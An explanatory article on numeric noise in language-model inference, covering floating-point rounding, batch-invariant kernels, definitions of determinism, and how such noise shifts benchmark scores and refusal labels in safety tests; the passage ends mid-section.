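# Should AI evaluators demand bitwise-deterministic inference or treat numeric noise statistically?

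## What is numeric noise, and what does it mean for inference to be deterministic?

Numeric noise is variation in a language model's output that comes only from rounding and the order of arithmetic, while the weights, prompt and decoding settings stay the same. It can make a model answer the same question differently even with all deliberate randomness switched off. Most users never notice, but evaluators, who test AI models for ability and safety, have more reason to care because others want to reproduce the scores they publish. Evaluators can use bitwise-deterministic inference, which means running a trained model so that the same prompt yields exactly the same numbers every time. Or they can allow the noise and treat it statistically, with repeated runs and error bars.

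### From scores to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

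| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and it uses no random numbers.

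At any higher temperature, the software draws a token at random. One way is to lay the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, generate a number in that range, and pick the token whose segment contains that number. In the toy case at temperature 1, a draw of 0.50 selects "look up order" and a draw of 0.70 selects "escalate". The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Under either rule, the software adds the new token to the text and the model computes fresh logits from the longer text, so one changed token alters the input to every later step.

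### Rounding

Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, and so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by researchers at an AI company, has a compact demonstration, in which 1e20 stands for a one followed by twenty zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Mathematically, the two sums are equal. In the first, 0.1 is so small next to the huge number that rounding discards it. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. The same post takes eight numbers whose exact total is zero, adds them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and gets more than a hundred different totals.

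Number formats that keep fewer digits round more coarsely. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23 binary digits of the fraction, FP16 keeps 10, and BF16, which is commonly used to run large models, keeps 7. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two small examples. Both 16-bit formats store 1.00012 as 1.0, and the order in which 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 are added changes the last digit of the sum in BF16 but not in FP32. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of long sums like these.

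### From server load to a different word

None of this explains why one machine would add the same numbers in different orders from one run to the next. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues share, is that a graphics chip (GPU) runs many threads at once and combines their partial sums in an order that depends on how the threads are scheduled. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for language models. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. They add that a model's forward pass, one run through its layers, normally involves no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

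A server processes users' requests together in batches because GPUs work most efficiently that way, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation, split up their work according to the batch size. With a large batch, one core may add up a hundred numbers by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may divide the same hundred numbers into five groups of twenty and combine the subtotals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the logits differ slightly in their last digits. Thinking Machines found that the first row of a matrix product came out different when computed alone than when computed along with 2,047 other rows.

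Numeric noise usually doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks, except when the top tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a BF16 example in which one configuration gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word. The first configuration's lead of almost six percentage points corresponds to a logit gap of only 0.125, which is the distance between neighboring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the two logits were in that range, a single rounding step was enough to close the gap.

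*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how rare such cases are. It ran Qwen2.5-0.5B over 32,640 token positions in FP16, first with each sequence alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 4.3% of positions where the two best logits lay within 0.05 of each other. Running the sequences alone a second time changed no top tokens. In a separate sweep over number formats on the same model, 320 top tokens changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The paper's models are small, but it cites earlier work on larger ones that found changes at 0.3 to 1.3% of positions.

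The second solo run supports the Thinking Machines account. It also shows that "noise" is a loose word, because the rounding error repeats exactly for a fixed batch shape. The error looks random to users only because they cannot see the load. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got the same statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, and for sequences of 512 tokens the differences vanished at every batch size they tried.

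Batch size is the largest source of variation on a running server, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), but there are others. An engine may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt with the same opening, and both can change the order of addition. In models that send each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks, other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks a token reaches. A different chip, number format or engine version also changes the arithmetic. Evaluators running their own hardware can at least record these configuration changes, but the output from someone else's server doesn't show how heavily loaded the server was.

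### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The best-known demonstration of the whole chain is also from Thinking Machines Lab, whose researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. They used greedy decoding and generated 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 distinct texts, and the most frequent one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's birthplace. From token 103, 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

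That first fork separated only 8 texts from the other 992, so nearly all of the variety arose later, as further near-ties repeatedly split the 992. The researchers then swapped in batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This second run is convincing evidence that the differences came from addition order changing with batch size.

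The result is weaker evidence of how large the noise is, because the figure of 80 comes from one prompt, one model, one answer length and the server's load that day. Different texts can also give equivalent answers. Queens is part of New York City, so a grader checking Feynman's birthplace would have marked all 1,000 completions correct.

### Greedy decoding and bitwise determinism

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) is a rule for picking a token from the logits, while bitwise determinism is a property of the computation that produces the logits. A system can have either without the other, though many people use "temperature 0" as a synonym for "deterministic".

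The Feynman test is a case of greedy decoding without determinism. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *GYROval* (2026), also warns that "results will not be fully deterministic" at temperature 0. Batching changes results only by changing the order of addition, although *GYROval* attributes the nondeterminism to batching rather than to the order-dependence of addition. Evaluators also can't always choose greedy decoding. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Microsoft lists temperature as unsupported for its hosted OpenAI reasoning models, and DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it.

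Sampling can also be deterministic, as Hydari and Iqbal argue step by step. Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights, the same text so far and the same random generator state. If the forward pass is deterministic, both copies compute the same probabilities. Their generators supply the same draw, so both pick the same token. The texts and generator states still match, so the argument repeats for the next token. Two rival inference engines, the widely used open-source vLLM and SGLang, support this. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* shows a request at temperature 0.7 with seed 42 whose output does not depend on batch size or order, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes the same feature.

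With a fixed seed but ordinary kernels, outputs are only partly reproducible. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that most modern engines sample by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers, so only numeric noise can still change the token, which it does when the top two totals nearly tie, as in greedy decoding. When the team recomputed a provider's outputs under the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched. Even if only one token in a hundred differs, and the mismatches are independent, a 300-token answer repeats in full only about 5% of the time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also found few divergences in tests of OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, concentrated at a small number of positions.

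Raising the temperature does not get rid of numeric noise. The noise shifts the token probabilities that a sampled run draws from (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026).

### Three things an evaluator might want

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish three targets. Suppose an evaluator runs a test of 500 questions twice.

Under **bitwise determinism**, the second run reproduces the first exactly, down to the bits of the logits. Under **distributional reproducibility**, individual answers may differ, but the share of correct answers or refusals stays the same apart from chance variation. Under **stable meaning**, which Joshi and colleagues call "semantic stability", the wording may change, but the substance of each answer, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, stays the same.

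Joshi and colleagues rank stable meaning as the weakest of the three, but a model can have the other two without it. For example, a model that answers "yes" to a borderline question 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time can be reproducible in distribution and bitwise deterministic for each seed, while its answer can change from one seed to another.

They also tie bitwise determinism to greedy decoding, since their definition excludes sampling. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an inference engine with machine-checked proofs of determinism, gives the most exact definition available, and it covers sampling. The definition compares any two runs with the same configuration, which includes the weights, the number formats, and everything about the platform and software that can affect a value. Inference is deterministic if any two requests, one from each run, that have the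 same prompt and starting sampler state produce the same token and bitwise-identical logits at every step for as long as both continue. One output may be shorter because its run stopped earlier. Other users' requests, the batch size and the cache contents may differ in any way between the runs.

The starting state of the sampler counts as part of the input, so seeded sampling can be deterministic. An evaluator can draw a thousand different answers with a thousand seeds and regenerate each one. The definition covers logits as well as text, so a server that returns the same words every time can still be nondeterministic if its logits vary. By that standard, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison in some of Qin and colleagues' tests but not in others.

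Inference is deterministic only with respect to a fixed configuration, so two laboratories with different GPUs can each run a fully deterministic system and get different answers to the same prompt. Determinism also does not imply correctness. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that returns zero for every logit and the same token every time, which is deterministic but useless. Karvonen and colleagues describe a real failure, a bug in Anthropic's inference service that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being sampled. A deterministic server with the same bug would have repeated its mistakes bit for bit.

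### Bug or variance

Researchers disagree about whether evaluators should want deterministic inference. Thinking Machines Lab regards numeric noise as a bug and rejects as "defeatism" the temptation to dismiss small numerical differences because language models are already probabilistic. Joshi and colleagues hold that a language model is a probability distribution, and that evaluators should measure how its outputs vary instead of forcing a single one. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and error bars of several sampled runs when the computing budget allows, and using FP32 arithmetic when relying on one greedy run. Karvonen and colleagues accept that batch-invariant kernels can remove much of the noise on fixed hardware, but they expect statistical methods to remain necessary because providers run different chips, kernels and engines, and users want to compare them.

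## How far does numeric noise move benchmark scores and safety findings?

Whether evaluators should treat numeric noise as a bug or as variance depends partly on how much it changes the numbers they publish. The Feynman test counted distinct texts, but evaluators mostly publish labels, such as correct or wrong and refused or complied, and averages of those labels. A rounding difference changes a label only if it changes a token and the new token changes the substance of the answer enough to change its label. This change of label is called a flip. The average doesn't change if equal numbers of items flip in each direction.

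Published figures for numeric noise range from 0.16% to more than nine percentage points. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted, so each figure can be interpreted only alongside the design of its study.

### Math and coding tests in twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues systematically tested benchmark scores by giving four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same problems under greedy decoding in 12 configurations. The configurations combined two Nvidia GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the four are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The team repeated all 12 configurations in BF16, FP16 and FP32, and for each format computed the standard deviation of accuracy, roughly how far a typical run falls from the average.

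The table gives the results in percentage points for two math tests. AIME'24 is the set of 30 problems from a 2024 American high-school competition, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
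| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

The FP32 columns are evidence that rounding caused the spread. The chips, GPU counts and batch sizes varied as before and only the arithmetic became more precise, yet the spread almost vanished.

The commonly repeated figure of 9.15 is a standard deviation across 12 runs on AIME'24, and it implies a gap of at least 17.5 points between the best and worst runs. People often quote it loosely. The abstract of *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy", and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) restates this as accuracy that varies by up to 9%, which a reader would take to mean a nine-point gap between best and worst. If R is the gap between the best and worst of 12 runs, the standard deviation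 is largest when six runs sit at each end, where it equals (R/2) × √(12/11). Setting this equal to 9.15 gives the smallest possible gap, R = 17.5. Each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.33 points, so the best and worst configurations differed by at least six problems out of 30. Yuan and colleagues list the individual scores for the six A100 configurations, where the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16 and exactly 13 every time in FP32.

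With only 30 problems, however, the test exaggerates any kind of noise. If each configuration redrew every answer at random with a 45% chance of success, about the model's average on the A100s, the standard deviation of the score would be √(0.45 × 0.55 / 30), or 9.1 points, which is close to the measured spread. On MATH500, where the model scores about 87%, the same formula gives 1.5 points, and the measured figure is 1.04. Most of the difference between nine points and one point therefore comes from the length of the test and the model's success rate on it, not from rounding having a larger effect on competition problems.

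The standard deviations are rough, because an estimate from 12 runs is typically off by about a fifth. This may be why FP16 shows more spread than BF16 in two places in the table. The scores of the two models without long reasoning had less room to vary on AIME'24, because those models solve few of its problems (about 11% and 4% when Yuan and colleagues sampled instead of decoding greedily). On three sets of programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the BF16 standard deviations for all four models were between 0.4 and 2.3 points.

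Numeric noise changed the text of answers far more than it changed scores. Yuan and colleagues counted a problem as divergent if its 12 answers were not all identical. For the Qwen-based reasoning model on MATH500, their main text puts the share of divergent problems at over 90% in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32, while their appendix gives 99.6% and 5.8%. The two FP32 figures disagree, but both are far below the BF16 ones. The BF16 answers diverged after 65 tokens on average, in responses that can run to thousands of tokens, so nearly all of them differed substantially in text. Accuracy still varied by only about a point. Length was less stable. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of an answer's length averaged about 9,200 tokens for this model, against 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Numeric noise is therefore a bigger concern for claims that a method shortens a model's reasoning than for claims about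 accuracy.

The 12 configurations vary both hardware and batch size, but the appendix tables make it possible to isolate batch size. With the chip and GPU count fixed, the standard deviation across batch sizes for the Qwen-based model in BF16 was 3.3 to 13.5 points on AIME'24 and 0.6 to 1.6 points on MATH500. Each of these figures comes from only three runs, so the differences between GPU setups are not very informative. Yuan and colleagues found no clear trend in accuracy by chip, GPU count or batch size. They did no large-scale experiments on models above 70 billion parameters, and they caution that larger models and other chips might behave differently.

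### Coding agents at temperature 0

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool such as a command line, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Its transcripts are long, so one changed token has more chances to affect the outcome. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues where unit tests decide whether the agent's fix works. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and relay messages. They ran each combination ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at a higher temperature, for 60,000 attempts in all.

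These are the temperature-0 results, as the mean percentage of issues solved plus or minus the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Model | nano-agent scaffold | R2E-Gym scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The abstract reports standard deviations above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", which is true of three of the six combinations. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym solved 19.8% of the issues (99) in its worst run and 25.2% (126) in its best. A developer who tested this agent twice without changing anything that matters could report a gain of five points. Bjarnason and colleagues note that papers often claim improvements of two or three points from single runs.

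In one of their cases, the task was to make a component of Django, a web framework, behave like an ordinary Python sequence. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to "search" for the relevant class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. The first run then looked inside a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second looked through a whole directory, found the right location and solved the task.

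The whole spread can't be attributed to rounding, because an agent's environment can also differ between runs. A search tool that scans files in parallel may list its matches in a different order each time. A command may time out on a busy machine but finish on an idle one. Tool output often contains timestamps, process numbers or temporary file names. All of this enters the model's context, so even deterministic inference would give a different continuation. Unit tests can also be flaky, so the same patch may pass in one run and fail in another. Two of the models ran on the team's own servers, but Devstral-2 ran on a hosted service from its developer, Mistral, where outsiders cannot see what else changed between runs.

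At temperature 0 with the nano-agent scaffold, the median first difference between two runs came at token 32 for Qwen3-32B and token 56 for DeepSWE-preview. Models are usually still writing their opening thoughts at that point, before any tool has returned anything, as in the Django case, so inference probably starts most of the splits. It is harder to establish how much of the final spread inference accounts for, because differences in tool output would have separated many of the same runs later anyway. Measuring this would require running the agents with deterministic inference and live tools, and then with ordinary inference and recorded tool outputs, and Bjarnason and colleagues did neither.

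*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a smaller study of tool use in Polish, found numeric noise that a repeat run missed. Some of its tasks came in pairs with the same prompt, tool set and step limit, so both tasks in a pair should have produced the same transcript at temperature 0. They matched in number of steps and tokens in 46 of 60 pairs for an 11-billion-parameter model, 32 of 60 for a 7-billion-parameter one and 31 of 60 for PLLuM, a Polish model. Yet when one control condition was rerun in full, all 80 transcripts were identical to the originals, even though the graphics driver and the CUDA software had changed. The paper suggests that the result depends on the prompt's position in the run, not on chance. That fits the account of rounding as an error that repeats whenever the computation repeats. An evaluator who runs the same script twice, in the same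 order on the same machine, may therefore get a perfect match and wrongly conclude that there is no noise.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose that between two runs of an N-item test, g items go from wrong to right and l items go from right to wrong. Then:

flip rate = (g + l) / N

change in accuracy = (g − l) / N

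If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the typical size of g − l is about √(g + l). The flip rate grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the typical change in accuracy grows only with the square root of that number.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a greedy rerun of four models with identical settings on 6,596 prompts, made up of several paraphrases of each of 902 grade-school math questions from the GSM8K benchmark. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about evenly in both directions, and accuracy did not shift systematically. For Qwen3-8B, 2.2% of outcomes flipped, or about 145 prompts. By the square-root rule, 145 evenly balanced flips would typically change the number of correct answers by about 12, or accuracy by 0.18 percentage points.

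An evaluator can ignore the flips when measuring the model's overall accuracy on GSM8K, but not when identifying which questions it can answer. In the same rerun of Qwen3-8B, the paper's estimate of the model's ability on an individual question, which draws on all the paraphrases, rose for 6.3% of the questions and fell for 5.3%, a change for 11.6% in total.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern on hosted models. The study ran each of 120 combinations of model, prompting strategy and task 30 times through providers' public interfaces. Shifts of a whole run up or down accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in item-level scores when comparing strategies and 0.6% when comparing models. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after allowing for the task, the system, item difficulty and the number of tokens. Items that flip between runs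 without changing the run's average would fall into that quarter.

Little of this is evidence about rounding specifically, since ordinary sampling also produces flips. However, Potatmitis and colleagues found about as much spread between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and they conclude that random token choice isn't the main cause. Rounding isn't the only other possible cause, because a provider can move requests between different hardware or change its software without telling anyone.

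A model's answer can change without affecting its accuracy score. *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. When asked which weather is likely where winds blow from the ocean to the shore, one such model, LLaDA, chose "frequent hurricanes" in an 8-bit integer format and "cold temperatures" in both BF16 and FP16. The correct answer was heavier rainfall, so all three formats scored zero on the question.

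On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Fang and colleagues report that LLaDA's accuracy varied across number formats with a standard deviation of 0.0006. They set this next to a "sample-level" standard deviation of 0.44, which they computed across questions within one configuration, so it doesn't measure numeric noise. When a model gets 73% of questions right, its scores of 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of √(0.73 × 0.27), or 0.44, even if it gives identical answers in every format. The better evidence for their argument is their count of changed predictions, which was substantial for several settings, including batch size, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

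### Refusals and batch size

Flips are a natural worry in safety tests, because a single harmful answer can matter more than an average. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching alone can turn a refusal into compliance. The study gave models the same prompts under different batch conditions, with greedy decoding, and checked whether the labels changed. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that test for bias. Ordinary questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as a control. Batching changes some labels of every kind, so finding changes in safety labels would mean little without that comparison.

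His first experiment covered 31,410 scored outputs from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%, which looks like a safety problem. In a smaller repeat on prompts chosen to be sensitive, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%.

Kadadekar then read the changed answers and found that only 17 of the 63 candidate flips were real changes in behavior. The other 73% were mistakes by the automatic scorer, which could, for example, count a reworded refusal as a change in behavior. He puts the corrected rate at about 0.16% of the full set, or roughly one case in 600, which is almost the same as the 0.14% for capability labels. Much of the apparent safety skew may therefore have come from the difficulty of scoring refusals automatically, though the comparison is not quite fair because only the safety rate was checked by hand.

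A larger experiment with 15 models and 127,224 records also found no general skew, with safety labels flipping 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Safety flip rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of alignment training did not predict which models were fragile. The best predictor was how often a model's text changed under batching, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is built in, because a label can hardly flip unless the text changes. Evaluators can still compare two sets of texts, without any scorer, to decide which models need a closer look.

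Kadadekar counted 159 changes from compliance to refusal in this experiment and 81 in the opposite direction, so batching made these models slightly more cautious on balance. In a third experiment, he varied which other requests shared a batch with the test prompt, and 28 of the 31 flips with a clear direction went toward unsafe answers. He found no overall effect on safety scores, but the experiment could only have detected a change of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate from his first experiment. He could also confirm that the requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases. The lack of an effect therefore rules out a large hazard but not a small one, and 31 flips are too few to settle the direction.

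In his last experiment, Kadadekar took 55 outputs whose scores had flipped before and reran them on an H100 GPU, once with standard vLLM and once with its batch-invariant kernels. Standard vLLM gave 22 label flips and 25 changed texts, while the batch-invariant kernels gave none of either. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent rounding caused these flips, because nothing else differed between the two modes. The experiment doesn't estimate how common flips are, because he selected outputs that had already flipped. Even among these, 33 kept their label when rerun under standard vLLM.

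Kadadekar acknowledges that he is an independent researcher working alone, that he reviewed the 63 candidates without a second reader, and that his evidence comes from small models. He also notes that the larger experiment scored answers by pattern matching, the kind of scoring that produced so many false flips in the initial one. He makes no claim about very large models, clusters that split a model over many chips, or sampling at higher temperatures. He recommends testing refusals at the batch setting users will get, but first checking for the effects of quantization (storing a model's weights in fewer bits), which he found to be much larger than those of batching.

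### Why another study found 7.8%

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, also measured flips in refusals at temperature 0 and found a rate almost 50 times higher. He sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. His headline result, that 18% to 28% of prompts flip, pools all the temperatures and so mostly reflects sampling noise. The temperature-0 data are relevant to numeric noise because the seed has no effect there and the five answers should be identical. At that temperature, the share of prompts with at least one flip was 4.9% for Gemma 3 12B, 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 12.0% for Qwen 3 8B, with a mean of 7.8%.

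| | Kadadekar | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a flip | A label that differs between batch conditions | A prompt whose five answers don't all get the same label |
| Prompts | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, bias questions | Harmful requests, including many about copyright |
| Scoring | Pattern matching, then review by one person | A language model choosing among three labels |
| Models | 1 to 3 billion parameters | 7 to 12 billion parameters |
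| Result | About 0.16% after review | 7.8% on average |

The number of repeats accounts for part of the gap. Suppose a borderline prompt gets its less common label with probability q on each run, independently of the other runs. Two runs then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), while five runs contain at least one disagreement with probability 1 − q⁵ − (1 − q)⁵. These probabilities are 18% and 41% for q = 0.1, and 50% and 94% for q = 0.5. Five runs therefore find roughly twice as many flipping prompts as two, so Larsen's 7.8% would shrink to about 3% to 4% in a comparison of two runs.

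Larsen's data contain a second illustration. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, a different judge model gave a single answer the same label as the majority of the five answers to that prompt in 98.7% of cases. If each of the other 1.3% of answers belonged to a different prompt, 6.5% of prompts would count as having flipped. Larsen uses the 98.7% to justify recommending a single run per prompt at temperature 0, even though the flip rate from the same experiment sounds alarming.

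The flip rate also depends on the choice of labels. Larsen's judge sorted answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Each added label creates another boundary that an answer can cross, and the one between refusal and partial compliance is especially blurry. When he merged the partial answers with one of the other groups, the flip rate over all temperatures fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on the group. He does not report the merged rates for temperature 0 alone.

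The judge also made errors. Larsen used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1, so it could give two different labels to the same answer. He checked this with prompts whose five answers were byte-identical, where any disagreement must come from the judge. The judge gave conflicting labels on one of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and on nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. So the judge alone caused at least nine of the 81 Qwen flips.

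The real number could be much higher. If the judge were equally erratic on the other 722 Qwen prompts, it alone would account for about 51 of the 81 flips. That is speculation, because answers that come out identical five times may well be unusual in other ways. Short stock refusals, for instance, would probably repeat exactly and be easy to judge. But the estimate agrees with Kadadekar's manual review of the answers, in which he had to discard 73% of his candidates. Larsen did no such review, and he says his temperature-0 rates combine variation in the model with noise from the judge.

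On the same GPU type and vLLM version, all five answers were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Among prompts whose answers differed, the label changed for about 19% with Llama and 10% with Qwen, after subtracting known judge errors. Qwen's text was far less stable, but most of its rewordings didn't change the label. Counting changed texts would therefore greatly overstate the difference between the two models in how often labels change.

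The prompts are probably another large part of the explanation. Larsen's set contained 112 requests involving copyright, and across all temperatures 89% of them were unstable, which he defined as fewer than 16 of 20 answers sharing a label. None of the self-harm requests were unstable. Models seem to be inconsistent about whether to reproduce a song lyric or a book passage, so a small change can alter the answer. Kadadekar's rate also more than tripled, from 0.51% to 1.68%, when he switched to the sensitive prompts.

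Combining these corrections roughly, 7.8% falls to about 3.4% after adjusting for the number of repeats, and to about 0.9% after keeping only 27% of that, as Kadadekar's review did with his own candidates. This is still almost six times his 0.16%. Differences in prompts could explain much of the remaining gap, as could differences between models, since the 15 models in his larger experiment ranged from 0% to 2.39%. The number format may also matter. Kadadekar used FP16, while Larsen's table of settings lists the GPU, batch size and software versions but no number format. If Larsen's models ran in BF16, which rounds more coarsely, they would have had more near-ties that numeric noise could flip.

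## Can numeric noise be averaged over like sampling noise?

Evaluators usually handle sampling noise by running a test several times and reporting the mean with error bars. The simplest way to handle numeric noise is to do the same, so that rounding errors average out along with the random draws. This often works, but it fails if every run contains the same error, because the mean then contains it too. Whether it works also depends on the temperature and on what the evaluator wants the score to represent.

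### Splitting a score's error into parts

Suppose an evaluator gives a model N questions and runs the test R times in each of K configurations. Question i has a probability pᵢ that the model answers it correctly, and the score is the share of all answers that are correct. The variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) is approximately:

variance = σ²/N + w/(N × K × R) + c²/K

Here σ² is the variance of pᵢ across questions, which is large when some questions are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible. It counts as error because a different set of N questions would have been harder or easier. The quantity w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the randomness in a single answer, which is highest for questions the model gets right half the time. The quantity c is the typical amount by which a configuration raises or lowers the score on the whole test.

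The separate term for configurations follows from the law of total variance, under which the total variance equals the average variance within a configuration (w) plus the variance of the mean scores across configurations (c). Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfiCoEvalChain*, use this law to argue for testing each model on many computers with different owners. Rounding errors that flip a few answers differently in each run add to w, while rounding errors that consistently lower the score on one type of chip add to c.

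More runs shrink only the w term. More questions shrink the σ² and w terms, and more configurations shrink the w and c terms. A configuration can also help on some questions and hurt on others without changing the average. More questions or configurations reduce that effect, but more runs in the same configuration do not.

As an example, suppose a model scores 60% on a test of 500 questions, with σ² = 0.18 and w = 0.06. These values are realistic, since Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured 0.19 and 0.05 for GPT-4.1 on a coding test in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* If configurations typically shift the score by one percentage point, which is only an assumption, then a single run has a variance, in squared percentage points, of 3.6 from the choice of questions, 1.2 from randomness in the answers and 1.0 from the configuration. The total is 5.8, so the standard error is √5.8 ≈ 2.4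 points.

The table shows the effect of collecting ten times as many answers. The last column leaves out the σ² term, which is appropriate if the evaluator only cares about these particular questions.

| Design | Standard error for new questions | Standard error for these questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 1 run | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 500 questions, 10 runs in one configuration | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 500 questions, 1 run in each of 10 configurations | 2.0 | 0.5 |
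| 5,000 questions, 1 run in one configuration | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 questions, split evenly across 10 configurations | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Running ten times in one configuration is the most common remedy, but it helps the least in this example. It doesn't reduce the one-point configuration shift, so even a thousand runs could not bring the error for these questions below one point. Spreading the same ten runs across ten configurations halves the error again.

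### When runs share an error

Averaging reduces an error only if the error differs from run to run. Rounding errors do not always differ, as the identical rerun in the Polish tool-use study shows. To average over numeric noise at temperature 0, evaluators have to change something that affects the rounding, such as the order of the prompts, the batch size or the chip.

Part of the error may stay the same between runs even if the rest varies. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured such a case in *The Price of an Explanation*. They had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash write programs to solve the 120 visual puzzles in the evaluation set of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. An automated search then mutated the programs and sometimes prompted the model for further edits. They ran one version of this setup eight times, with the same starting programs and random seed for the search. The runs scored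 between 63.3 and 68.3 puzzles, counting partial credit, with a standard deviation of 1.86. The scores of 23 puzzles changed between runs.

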